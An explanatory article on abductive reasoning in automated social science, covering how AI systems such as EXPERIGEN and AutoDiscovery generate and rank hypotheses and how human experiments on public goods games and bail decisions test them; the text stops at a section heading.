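# Abductive reasoning in automated science: how AI systems propose explanations of social patterns and how human experiments test them

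## Abduction, mechanisms and the steps of an automated inquiry

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, moves from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it if true. A physician reasons this way from symptoms to a disease. In the nineteenth century, the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an unseen planet was making Uranus stray from its predicted orbit, and observers soon found Neptune. The philosopher Igor Douven describes this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). Since about 2024, researchers have built AI systems that propose explanations for human and social behaviour, and a few teams have tested the proposals on real people. Most of these systems rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can write hypotheses, code and study designs.

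### A pattern with several possible explanations

People in a group tend to give more to a common project when one member, the leader, gives first and the others can see how much. Economists study this with the public goods game. In the version that Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. Each player then earns:

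payoff = 20 − own gift + 0.4 × (sum of all four gifts)

Each token given costs the giver 1 and returns 0.4 to every player, including the giver. If all four players give everything, each ends with 32 instead of 20. But a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44, and whatever the others do, a player earns more by keeping than by giving. Followers still earn more by keeping when there is a leader, and a selfish leader can foresee that they will keep. Standard theory therefore predicts no gifts, with or without a leader.

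Experiments give a different result. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the raw data of 11 studies, with 369 groups, in which some groups had a randomly chosen leader and in others everyone gave at the same time. Having a leader raised giving by 11 to 13 percentage points of what the players had received, depending on the statistical controls.

Followers may give more after a leader's large gift for several reasons. One possibility is signalling, where the leader knows something about the project that the others do not, and followers take a large gift as evidence that the project is worth paying for. Another is reciprocity, where followers repay generosity with generosity and stinginess with stinginess, even when doing so leaves them worse off. A third is that many people will give if they expect others to give, and a generous leader may raise each follower's estimate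 of how much the others will give. To someone who has seen only the pattern, each of these is a candidate mechanism, a proposed but untested explanation of how the leader's gift leads followers to give more.

### From suspecting a hypothesis to accepting it

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", gave it a form that Douven discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. In substance it runs:

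- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect A.

In Peirce's schema, let C, the surprising fact, be the extra giving in groups with a leader, and let A, the explanation, be reciprocity. The extra giving is surprising if one expects players to maximise their earnings. If followers repay generosity, it is to be expected, so there is reason to suspect that they do. Signalling or beliefs could take the place of A just as well, so the schema gives reason to suspect all three explanations but no way to choose among them.

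In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if followers respond to a leader's gift only because they learn about the project from it, and these followers already know what they would learn, then they will not respond. Induction extends an observed frequency to new cases. Leaders raised average giving across 369 groups, so they will probably raise it in the next batch of groups too. This prediction requires no explanation of why leaders matter. Douven distinguishes abduction from induction on the grounds that only abduction appeals to explanation. Neither guarantees its conclusion. New information can also undermine an abduction without making its premises false. Someone who inferred that the leader's gift signals the project's value will drop that inference on learning that the followers already knew the value.

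Peirce put the three kinds of reasoning in sequence. Abduction supplies a hypothesis, deduction derives testable consequences from it, and induction determines how far the tests support it.

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed to a gap at the start of that sequence. Peirce had said that only abduction introduces new ideas, but A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of reciprocity beforehand. Frankfurt considered a more modest reading, in which abduction selects which of the hypotheses people have already thought of deserve investigation. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and a criterion that admits them all is not much use. Douven doubts this objection, because a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and there may be few satisfactory explanations.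 In 2008 Gerhard Schurz defended a view close to Peirce's. He treats patterns of abduction as search strategies for finding a promising conjecture to test in reasonable time.

Anyone who wants to automate abduction faces Frankfurt's problem. Thinking of a hypothesis differs from judging whether it is worth pursuing, and a method for one may not help with the other.

Inference to the best explanation, a name that goes back to a 1965 paper by Gilbert Harman, means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. The textbook rule is to infer that the best of the candidate explanations is true. "Best" usually means best on balance in simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, though Douven concedes that philosophers do not understand any of these virtues particularly well. Peter Lipton and other philosophers of science have nonetheless argued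 that such inference is central to scientific method. Many who like the general idea find the textbook rule too strong and would infer only that the best explanation is probably true, or approximately true.

The rule also depends on which explanations are on the list. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* reads Harman's inference as abduction with a warrant, and raises the worry that in typical cases nobody can eliminate all the rivals. The true explanation may also be missing from the list. For example, Jack and Recalde (2013), in *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, also discuss social status, which was not among the three candidates above. Followers may want to be associated with a high-ranking leader.

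Writers on AI often merge the two senses. Ding, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding emergence in complex systems using abductive AI*, introduce abductive reasoning as "inference to the best explanation" and a page later describe it, after Peirce, as generating plausible hypotheses. The difference matters when someone reports that a machine has "discovered" a mechanism by abduction. When a system proposes reciprocity as an explanation, its users have a reason to investigate it, but whether they should believe it depends on how well it explains the pattern compared with signalling, beliefs and other possible causes.

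### What counts as a mechanism

A mechanism is the process by which a cause produces its effect. Social scientists have never agreed on a much more exact definition (one review in 2001 listed 24), so Ylikoski's *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* gives four general features instead, following *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences* (2010), his review with Peter Hedström. A mechanism is always for a particular effect, and it is causal. It has a structure, meaning parts whose properties, activities and relations together produce the effect. It also belongs to a hierarchy, because any explanation that uses it assumes some components that a lower-level mechanism would explain. The belief mechanism fits this description well. Its effect is extra giving, and its parts are a leader, some followers, a visible gift and the followers' expectations. The explanation assumes that many people give when they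 expect others to, which is for psychologists to explain.

A correlation establishes neither a causal effect nor a mechanism. Suppose a survey showed that charities with generous chairpersons collect more money. The chairpersons may inspire donors, or generous people may prefer to chair charities that already have generous donors. Claiming a causal effect means claiming that donations would have been different if the chairperson had acted differently and nothing else had changed. Random assignment supports that kind of claim, and the experimenters in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's 11 studies chose their leaders by lot. They established that having a leader raises giving, and did not need to know how it does so.

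A label can easily hide that ignorance. In a later survey, *Social Mechanisms*, Ylikoski complains that social scientists often name a supposed mechanism after its outcome without explaining how it works. "Leading by example" is such a name. Ylikoski recommends a scheme by the sociologist James Coleman, who asked for three links: how a social situation changes what individuals believe, want or are able to do; how that changes their actions; and how the actions combine into a social outcome.

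Gächter and Renner's experiment comes close to filling in all three for beliefs. They paid players to estimate what others would give, and had followers estimate after seeing the leader's gift. The followers' estimates were strongly related to that gift, especially in the first round. Players with the same expectation gave the same amount whether or not their group had a leader, as one would expect if leaders influence giving by changing expectations. Gifts also affected later rounds. Over ten rounds, followers came to put more weight on what the other followers had given before than on what the leader was giving now, so it was hard to raise giving in a group that started low. The link from beliefs to gifts is weaker than the others. The experimenters assigned leaders but only measured beliefs, so something else that varies with beliefs could be driving the gifts.

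Data can separate rival mechanisms only where they imply different results. Jack and Recalde created such a case in 52 communities in rural Bolivia, where residents could contribute to environmental education books for the local school. They gave only some participants information about the quality of the books. If leaders matter because their gifts signal quality, informed people should be less influenced by them. This was true when leaders were drawn at random from the community. When the elected local authority led, informed participants followed the example as readily as uninformed ones. So signalling seems to account for part of an ordinary neighbour's influence, while status, reciprocity or something else is probably at work when the authority leads. In the laboratory game, the leader effect appears even though everyone knows the payoff formula and there is no hidden quality to signal,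 so the same pattern can evidently have different mechanisms in different places.

### The steps, and who carries them out

An automated inquiry into a question like this has six steps:

1. Observe a pattern that needs explaining.
2. Generate candidate mechanisms.
3. Rank them.
4. Design a test on which the leading candidates disagree.
5. Collect the data.
6. Revise the candidates and, if need be, start again.

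Researchers were automating such steps before LLMs existed. DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965, proposed molecular structures that would explain a chemist's measurements, and by 2009 a robot called Adam was forming hypotheses about yeast genes and running the laboratory experiments to test them. Both relied on hand-coded knowledge of a narrow field, whereas an LLM can propose explanations in ordinary language on almost any topic, write the materials and code for a study, and simulate the participants.

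*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes S-Researcher, a system that covers most of the list. The user enters a research question, and the system chooses between inductive, deductive and abductive modes, which its builders took from Peirce. It then writes a study protocol and turns it into a computer simulation, in which LLMs are prompted to act as people in the study would. Other LLM-based components choose the variables to compare, run the statistics, criticise the analysis and draft a report, and the human researcher can step in at any stage. In abductive mode, the system starts from an unexplained observation and designs experiments that vary the possible causes to test them against one another. The team tried this on leaders and followers in a public goods game, first in simulation and then with people.

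Ding and colleagues sketch a tighter loop for complex systems in general. One AI component proposes a small-scale mechanism, and another simulates its large-scale consequences. Any mismatch between the simulation and the observed pattern guides the next proposal, until the two match. A further component translates the result into formulas or rules that people can read.

A simulation in which followers reciprocate would reproduce the leader effect, as would one in which they update their beliefs or, if the project's value is uncertain, a signalling simulation. Ylikoski counts such a success as a real achievement because it shows that a mechanism could produce the outcome, but many mechanisms usually could, and finding the actual one takes evidence that distinguishes between them. Matching the original pattern completes the loop Ding and colleagues describe, but the fourth and fifth steps on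 the list above are still needed.

### A few statistical terms

The results of such tests come in a standard vocabulary, and the leader effect can illustrate most of it.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. Researchers may give it in natural units, as with the 11 to 13 percentage points above, or divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the observations vary. Contributions in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so having a leader raised contributions by roughly half a standard deviation.

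A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. For the leader effect it was below 0.01, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a hundred tries. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is false. A small p-value for the leader effect also does not favour reciprocity over beliefs, because both predict the effect.

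Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if an effect of a given size exists. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, an experimenter needs about 64 independent observations in each condition. Players in a group influence each other, so in these games each group counts as one independent observation. Gächter and Renner had twelve groups with a leader and twelve without, which gives a power of only about 20 percent for an effect of that size. Eisenkopf and Kölpin mention four studies that failed to confirm that leaders raise giving, one of them by Gächter and Renner. With samples this small, many failures would occur even if the effect were present in every study.

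An analysis is exploratory when the researcher searches the data for patterns, and confirmatory when it tests a prediction fixed in advance. For example, a researcher who looks through old experiments and notices that leaders seem to matter more in large groups has found a hypothesis by exploration, and must test it on data that did not suggest it. Preregistration helps readers tell the two kinds of analysis apart. Researchers record the hypothesis and the planned analysis before they see the data, usually in a dated public registry, and readers can later compare the plan with what the researchers report.

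## How a system generates candidate explanations from data

Peirce's schema applies only once somebody has thought of a hypothesis, so an automated system needs a way to generate one. Researchers have tried three approaches. Some train a flexible model to predict behaviour, then look for anything the model uses that existing theories leave out. Others have an LLM read the data and state hypotheses in words. Still others search for rules of individual behaviour that reproduce a group pattern in a simulation.

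### Naming what a predictor uses

Machine-learning models often predict people's choices, for example between gambles, better than the best economic theories do. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, see an opportunity in this, because a model that predicts new cases better than a theory does is presumably using some regularity that the theory lacks. A system that starts with a large set of recorded decisions, along with information that the decision-makers had, should produce a description of the missing regularity that a person can understand. This is hard because the model may contain millions of numbers, none of which stands for a concept.

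*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) applies the whole process to decisions by American judges. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. The data cover arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020, and include each defendant's charge, criminal record and police photograph, and the judge's decision. The researchers trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results for 9,604 others, in which judges jailed 23.3 percent of the defendants.

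One model used the charge, record, age and sex. Another, a neural network, used only the photograph. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailed defendant has a higher predicted chance of jail than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two models combined reached 0.780, and the photograph network alone reached 0.625. The photograph's share of the improvement over guessing was therefore:

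(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6 percent

By another measure, R², the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, the photograph contributed about a quarter (0.03 out of 0.11). These are shares of what the models could predict, and most of the variation in judges' decisions remained unpredictable. Still, the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, compared with a gap of 4.8 points between violent and non-violent charges.

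The network's predictions might only have reflected what psychologists already knew. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and added age, sex and race. To capture hunches that nobody had written down, they also showed people pairs of real photographs, matched on sex, race and age, and paid them for guessing correctly which defendant the judge had jailed. The guesses were right 51.4 percent of the time. Together, the ratings, demographics and guesses accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. They also explained about half as much of the variation in the judges' decisions as the network did (an R² of 0.016 against 0.033). Something in the photographs was therefore correlated with jailing that neither published research nor ordinary intuition had identified.

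### How people named the features and checked them

A common way to interpret an image model is to highlight the pixels that most affect its prediction. When the researchers tried this on a network that estimates age, almost the whole face was highlighted, so the result did not show what to look for. Comparing real photographs does not work well either, because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

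Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore made artificial pairs of faces. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, until the first could produce realistic police photographs. A program then changed one of these faces in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail while keeping the face plausible. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13 percent for one face and 41 percent for the other. The two faces in a pair look much alike, and their remaining differences should mostly be ones that affect the prediction. The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. Participants picked the older face 97.8 percent of the time, and 81.5 percent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

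The researchers asked 54 online participants to interpret the jail pairs. If the researchers had done this themselves, they might have projected their own ideas onto the faces, as people do with inkblots, and nobody could have told whether the hypothesis came from them or from the procedure. Each participant saw 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. When they then described the differences they had noticed, nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

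Participants could agree on a description that had little to do with the prediction, so 343 other people rated the real photographs for grooming. A one-standard-deviation increase in grooming was associated with a 1.7 percentage point lower predicted chance of jail. To look for a second feature, the researchers trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that it could not rely on either. They made new artificial faces and showed them to 52 people. About 22 percent of the comments described one face as heavier, wider or rounder, and ratings of the real photographs again confirmed that the feature was linked to the prediction.

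Both features also predicted judges' decisions. Defendants who scored one standard deviation higher on grooming had a jail rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and the same difference in heaviness of face went with a rate 2.8 points lower. The researchers had run many models on the 9,604 cases while writing the article, so they held out another 19,009 cases and opened them only after the journal had accepted it. The main results were similar. The two features captured only part of what the network used. The known factors explained 22 percent of its predictions, and adding the two features raised this to only 27 percent. Some of the rest is probably error, but the network's prediction still helped to predict judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for every named feature.

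People who work in the courts did not seem to know about these features either. When fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained how they thought judges decide, they mentioned nothing about appearance apart from race. Their guesses about judges' decisions, based on real photographs, were about as predictive as the network's. Combining the two roughly doubled the explained variation, so the staff and the network were apparently using different information.

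These associations do not establish that grooming or a heavy face causes a judge to release someone. Judges might, for instance, be using the face as a sign of real risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the face-based prediction tracked rearrest only about half as strongly as this explanation would require. Their conclusion is tentative because they could observe rearrest only among people whom judges had released. They also had people rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and poverty, and controlled for drug charges, but the associations remained.

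In an experiment that came closer to a causal test, participants played the judge and saw artificial faces with randomly assigned charges and records. A program had randomly varied how well groomed or how heavy each face looked. Participants chose jail more often for the less groomed and thinner faces. Because the changes to the faces were random, this result supports the claim that they affected participants' choices. But the participants were not judges, and a change meant to alter grooming may have altered something else about the face. As the researchers say, only an experiment in real courts could settle whether grooming and heaviness affect judges' decisions.

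The procedure needs many recorded decisions and a behaviour that a model can predict. Its generative network can vary only what it has learned to depict. People also have to name what they see, so the procedure cannot produce a concept that nobody yet has.

### Using the gap to repair a theory

A researcher who already has a theory can use a flexible model more directly. Suppose that in some case the theory predicts t, the flexible model predicts m, and the person does y. The theory's error then splits into two parts:

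y − t = (y − m) + (m − t)

If the flexible model is good, the first part is mostly chance, which no theory could eliminate. The second part is error that a better theory would eliminate. Someone who studies only the raw errors, y − t, may spend a long time trying to explain noise.

In 2020 Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths turned this into a method called scientific regret minimization. The researcher finds the cases where m and t differ most, works out what they have in common, adds it to the theory and repeats. The three tried it on part of the data from the Moral Machine, a website whose visitors had made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. They came to suspect, among other things, that people hold children less responsible than adults for crossing the road illegally.

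In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues used the method with Centaur, an LLM they had further trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. Given the data, another LLM proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, in which people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted mix of the two considerations. The revised rule was still understandable to a person and fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

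The method depends on m being right. If the flexible model makes a systematic mistake, the difference m − t suggests a gap in the theory that does not exist, and the researcher may damage a sound theory by trying to fill it. Someone still has to guess what the poorly predicted cases have in common, and several guesses may fit them.

### Having an LLM read the data and propose hypotheses

An LLM can read a few examples, draw on what it learned in training, and write a hypothesis in ordinary language. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) presents EXPERIGEN, a system that does this and also tests the hypotheses on the data. Its input is a collection of texts or images, each with an outcome. One collection comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed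 their mind. The output is a list of statements about features associated with the outcome, each with a p-value and an effect size.

The system has two LLM-based components, a Generator and an Experimenter. The Generator proposes a hypothesis from a summary of the data, five randomly chosen examples and a description of the available tests. The Experimenter chooses how to measure the concepts in the hypothesis, which other variables to control for and which statistical test to run. It can write and run code to measure something like the length of a reply, but for a concept such as "uses an emotional appeal", it has an LLM label every item.

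The search runs in two loops. In the outer loop, the Generator looks for a new starting point. Sengupta and colleagues describe its aim with a formula:

score of H = plausibility of H + novelty of H compared with the hypotheses already accepted

The formula describes the instructions in the prompt. The LLM judges plausibility and novelty as it writes, and no program calculates this score. The idea comes from Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing what to test next when each test takes a lot of time or money.

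Each starting hypothesis then enters the inner loop. The Experimenter tests it and returns the p-value, the effect size and suggestions. The Generator stays close to the original idea, but may add a condition, add a control or propose another explanation for the result, and the Experimenter tests the new version. After a set number of rounds, the system either accepts a version that has passed its significance threshold or drops the idea. It tightens the threshold to allow for the repeated tests. Accepted hypotheses go into a bank that the Generator reads before it chooses its next starting hypothesis.

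On the Change My View data, the Generator proposed that earlier replies are more persuasive. The first test supported this, and later rounds looked for other explanations:

- The first reply to a post succeeded 19.9 percent of the time and later ones 9.5 percent, so being first might matter more than being early. A model with both variables found a separate effect of each.
- Skilled debaters might simply reply faster. Controlling for twelve features of a reply's quality did not weaken the effect.
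- Late replies might fail because the original poster has left. The effect hardly changed among replies that arrived while the poster was probably still active.

The wording the system finally accepted does not quite match these tests. It puts the best time to reply between 30 minutes and two hours after the post, although an earlier round had found a steady decline and no best time. A hypothesis in ordinary language can differ from its evidence in this way, so readers need to check it against the analysis.

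### How much the loops add

Sengupta and colleagues compared EXPERIGEN with two earlier systems, which they describe as judging hypotheses only by how well they predict. HypoGeniC shows an LLM small batches of examples and keeps the hypotheses that predict best. HypotheSAEs starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, rewrites these lists so that each number tends to track a single concept. An LLM then describes the useful concepts in words.

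In the comparison, the same LLM, GPT-4o, or a simple statistical model used each system's hypotheses to predict new cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column is for GPT-4o with three worked examples and no hypotheses. The hotel, stress and headline tests use data from a different source or period than the search did.

| Task | EXPERIGEN | HypoGeniC | HypotheSAEs | Examples only |
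|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 85.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Spot posts that express stress | 80.8 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 81.6 |
| Pick the more engaging headline | 66.5 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 62.9 |
| Tell the party of a speaker in Congress | 79.4 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| Tell which replies changed a view | 77.5 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 69.0 |

EXPERIGEN's hypotheses beat those of the earlier systems on all of these tasks. But GPT-4o, given a few examples, did nearly as well on some tasks and slightly better on the stress posts (last column). High accuracy with a list of hypotheses is therefore weak evidence for any single hypothesis on the list. EXPERIGEN also found 157 statistically significant hypotheses across ten data sets, compared with 37 for HypoGeniC and 76 for HypotheSAEs.

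Refinement accounts for much of the difference. On the hotel reviews, the full system found 16 significant hypotheses, compared with 6 for a version with no inner loop. A version whose Generator saw only a list of the data fields, with no example reviews, found 4. So the Generator was using the reviews as well as what it had learned in training.

The Experimenter also makes mistakes. The researchers tested whether it could confirm 20 hypotheses from published studies. With EXPERIGEN's usual LLM, it handled 70 percent of the easy ones correctly and 50 percent of those that needed several steps. With a stronger LLM, the figures were 90 and 70 percent. A system that gets half of the complicated analyses wrong will reject good hypotheses and may keep bad ones. Experts who reviewed a sample of EXPERIGEN's hypotheses still rated them moderately or strongly novel in 88 percent of their 25 reviews,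 and a company later tested one of the system's hypotheses on a live website.

### "I ask unanimous consent"

A hypothesis that EXPERIGEN rejected illustrates the inner loop. The task was to tell from a speech in the US Congress whether the speaker was a Republican or a Democrat. Both HypotheSAEs and EXPERIGEN picked out the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign of a Republican. The association was statistically significant, and HypotheSAEs kept the hypothesis, although the phrase alone identified the party correctly only about 53 percent of the time.

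EXPERIGEN's Generator next examined the phrase's function. Members use it to move routine business along, which is mostly the majority party's job. The Experimenter found that majority members used it about 3.2 times as often as minority members, and that about 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

Those two facts are enough to produce a false party difference. Suppose each party gives 1,000 speeches, 950 of them in sessions with a Republican majority. Suppose also that majority members use the phrase in 3.2 percent of their speeches and minority members in 1 percent, whatever their party. The expected counts are:

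Republicans: 950 × 0.032 + 50 × 0.010 ≈ 31

Democrats: 950 × 0.010 + 50 × 0.032 ≈ 11

The phrase would look strongly Republican in this sample even though party made no difference at all.

When the Experimenter put party and majority status into the same model, the coefficient for majority status was 0.28 and clearly significant, while the one for party fell from 0.30 to 0.02. It then checked the 103rd Congress, which had a Democratic majority. Democrats used the phrase more often in that Congress, and the system rejected the hypothesis.

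This answer rests on a small part of the data. Within one chamber in one session, either all the Republicans are in the majority or none are, so only a change of majority can separate the two explanations. The paper dates the speeches inconsistently, to 2005–2007 in one place and to the 104th through 109th Congresses (1995 to early 2007) in another. The longer span makes more sense, because Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2005 and 2006. But the check on the 103rd Congress does not depend on the mix of sessions in the main sample, and one would expect a reversal there if the majority's role explains the phrase.

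HypotheSAEs also had access to the record of which party held the majority, but it kept the false explanation because its procedure had no step for finding alternatives. EXPERIGEN can control for an alternative explanation only if its Generator proposes it and the dataset includes the relevant information. If the dataset had not included the session of each speech, no number of inner-loop iterations would have exposed the mistake.

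### Searching for rules that reproduce a group pattern

The third approach is the loop of proposal, simulation and correction that Ding and colleagues sketch. The researcher supplies a group pattern and a range of possible rules for the group's members, and the loop searches for rules that reproduce the pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, could guide the search, and that neural networks could predict simulation outcomes faster than traditional methods. They also suggest that symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, could make the result readable to people.

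The article's one worked example concerns networks such as ecosystems and power grids, where the failure of a few critical points can bring down the whole network. The team trained an AI system to choose which points to remove, then used symbolic regression to derive a formula for how much each point contributes to the network's resilience. This shows that a search can produce a readable formula. But the example involves no people, and finding the points on which a network depends is a different problem from finding the rules that people follow, so the article's approach to social patterns remains a proposal.

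As with the leader effect, different rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose that in a repeated public goods game the average gift starts at 10 tokens and falls by a tenth each round. Here are two sets of rules that would do it:

- Every player gives 90 percent of the previous round's average.
- Every player gives 10 tokens per round, but after each round each remaining giver has a 10 percent chance of quitting for good.

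With either set, the expected average in round n is:

10 × 0.9^(n−1)

By the tenth round, the average has fallen to about 3.9 tokens. In a large population the two curves are practically identical, so comparing only the averages gives no basis for choosing between the two sets of rules, and a match shows only that a set is sufficient to produce the curve.

Data on individuals would distinguish the two sets of rules. In round ten, everybody gives about 3.9 tokens under the first set, while under the second, roughly four players in ten give 10 and the rest give nothing. An experiment could also distinguish them. If researchers told the players that the previous average was 10 when it was really 4, gifts would jump back up under the first set and stay where they were under the second. To help find such a test, a researcher can simulate both sets of rules under many conditions and look for one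 where the results differ.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, recommend running such experiments inside simulations by changing one input and comparing the resulting histories. They acknowledge that models of interacting individuals often fail to convince people that the simulated mechanism is the real one. Running more simulations does not solve this problem, because the results show only what the simulated players would do.

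### Mechanism or predictive feature

For the kind of work they survey, Dell and Rambachan define a hypothesis as a function that assigns a number to each item of data. For example, a photograph gets a score for grooming, or a speech gets a 1 if it contains a certain phrase and a 0 if it does not. Researchers can then check whether the number correlates with the outcome in new data. The definition does not require an explanation of how the feature causes the outcome.

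Ludwig and Mullainathan offer grooming and heavy faces as hypotheses worth a causal test, but even a successful test would not show why these features influence judges. A judge might take a neat appearance as a sign of a stable home, feel more sympathy for a neat person, or read neatness as respect for the court. Reliable information about the defendant's housing should weaken the effect of grooming more if judges are inferring a stable home than if they are feeling sympathy. The procedure has found a feature that still needs an explanation, which in Peirce's terms is closer to the surprising fact than to the hypothesis.

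Scientific regret minimization can produce a candidate mechanism when the theory being revised already describes a process. For example, the rule that Binz and colleagues arrived at describes how people combine the number of positive ratings with the reliability of the experts to make a choice. The evidence for this rule is that it predicts people's choices well, but a different mental process could produce the same choices.

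Many of EXPERIGEN's accepted hypotheses simply describe features, such as fake hotel reviews containing more intensifiers like "very". The result on early replies is more informative because the tests made some explanations less likely, including the idea that late replies fail because the poster has left. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the first reply's advantage to visibility and say that posters read early comments more carefully. This is a possible mechanism, but none of the six tests measured how carefully anyone read. The rejected hypothesis about Congress led to a fuller explanation than most of the accepted ones did, namely that the majority party manages routine business and its members use the phrase to do so.

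A simulation provides an explanation in the form of a mechanism from the start. Its rules define what each individual responds to and does, and running them shows how those actions add up to the group pattern. AUTO-PSYCH, a system that writes psychological theories as programs, has a similar advantage, because a program cannot run until somebody has specified every step. But specifying the steps provides no evidence that real people take them. The two sets of rules for declining gifts are equally complete as programs, so their completeness cannot show which, if either, people follow.

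## Ranking candidates when the true explanation may be missing

Systems like EXPERIGEN can propose more hypotheses than most teams could test on people, so teams need a way to rank them. But ranking can't identify the true explanation if the list doesn't include it.

### Scores and what they favour

Many systems prefer the hypotheses that predict best. A rule with more parameters, or adjustable numbers, usually fits the data it was tuned on more closely, even if the extra parameters capture only noise. Researchers correct for this by scoring the rule on held-out data, which they set aside before the search, or by subtracting a penalty for complexity. One common penalty, the Akaike information criterion, amounts to ranking rules by:

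score = log-likelihood − number of parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the tuned rule assigns to what people did. Suppose a rule for followers' gifts has two parameters and a log-likelihood of −520, and a more elaborate one has six parameters and a log-likelihood of −517. Subtracting the number of parameters from each log-likelihood gives scores of −522 and −523, so the simpler rule ranks slightly higher. A score like this measures only prediction, so an uninterpretable neural network might beat both rules.

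A posterior probability is the probability of a hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes's rule gives it as:

posterior of H = (prior of H × probability of the data if H is true) / (sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

A hypothesis's prior is its probability before the new evidence, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. In an invented example, three explanations of the leader effect (beliefs, reciprocity and signalling) each have a prior of one third. An experiment then produces a result that had a probability of 0.42 if beliefs are the mechanism, 0.12 if reciprocity is and 0.06 if signalling is. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability, then dividing by the sum of the three products, gives posteriors of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The posterior favours hypotheses that were credible to begin with and made the result likely. But dividing by the sum forces the posteriors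 to add up to one, which assumes that the true explanation is on the list.

A system can also look for results that change expectations. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a system that receives a data set but no research question. LLM-based components propose a hypothesis, then write and run code to test it on the data. The system asks an LLM several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it. It turns the counts of yes and no into two Beta distributions, which are curves showing how likely each possible degree of support is:

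before: Beta(1 + yes before, 1 + no before)

after: Beta(1 + yes before + yes after, 1 + no before + no after)

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the LLM answers yes 8 times out of 10 before the result and once out of 10 after it, the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.45 and the surprise is about 2.4. If it instead answers yes all 10 times after the result, the mean rises to 0.86, but the system records no surprise because it does so only when the mean crosses 0.5.

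Each surprising hypothesis earns one point. A tree search, similar to those in game-playing programs, then chooses which earlier hypothesis to develop next, balancing branches that have earned many points against branches it has hardly explored. With a limit of 500 hypotheses per data set, this search found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than the alternatives across 21 data sets. People with advanced degrees in science or engineering found 67 percent of a sample of its results surprising. The share rated surprising was 11 percent when the search instead followed the LLM's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising.

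Surprise helps identify which results deserve a second look, but it is a poor guide to whether they are true. A correct hypothesis scores zero if the LLM expected it, while a coding error that reverses a result can earn a point. Annotators judged about 98 percent of a sample of the system's analyses valid, but faulty analyses are probably more common among the surprising results.

The easiest score to obtain is an LLM's own rating of plausibility, novelty or interest. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes how LLM-based components of Google's AI co-scientist review one another's ideas and run competitions between them. The system's top-ranked answer to a question about how genes move between bacteria matched a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had confirmed but not yet published. This is only one case, and such ratings do not always identify better candidates.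 When Agarwal and colleagues used LLM ratings of interest or usefulness to guide their search, people found the resulting hypotheses no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches.

### Whether explaining well is evidence of truth

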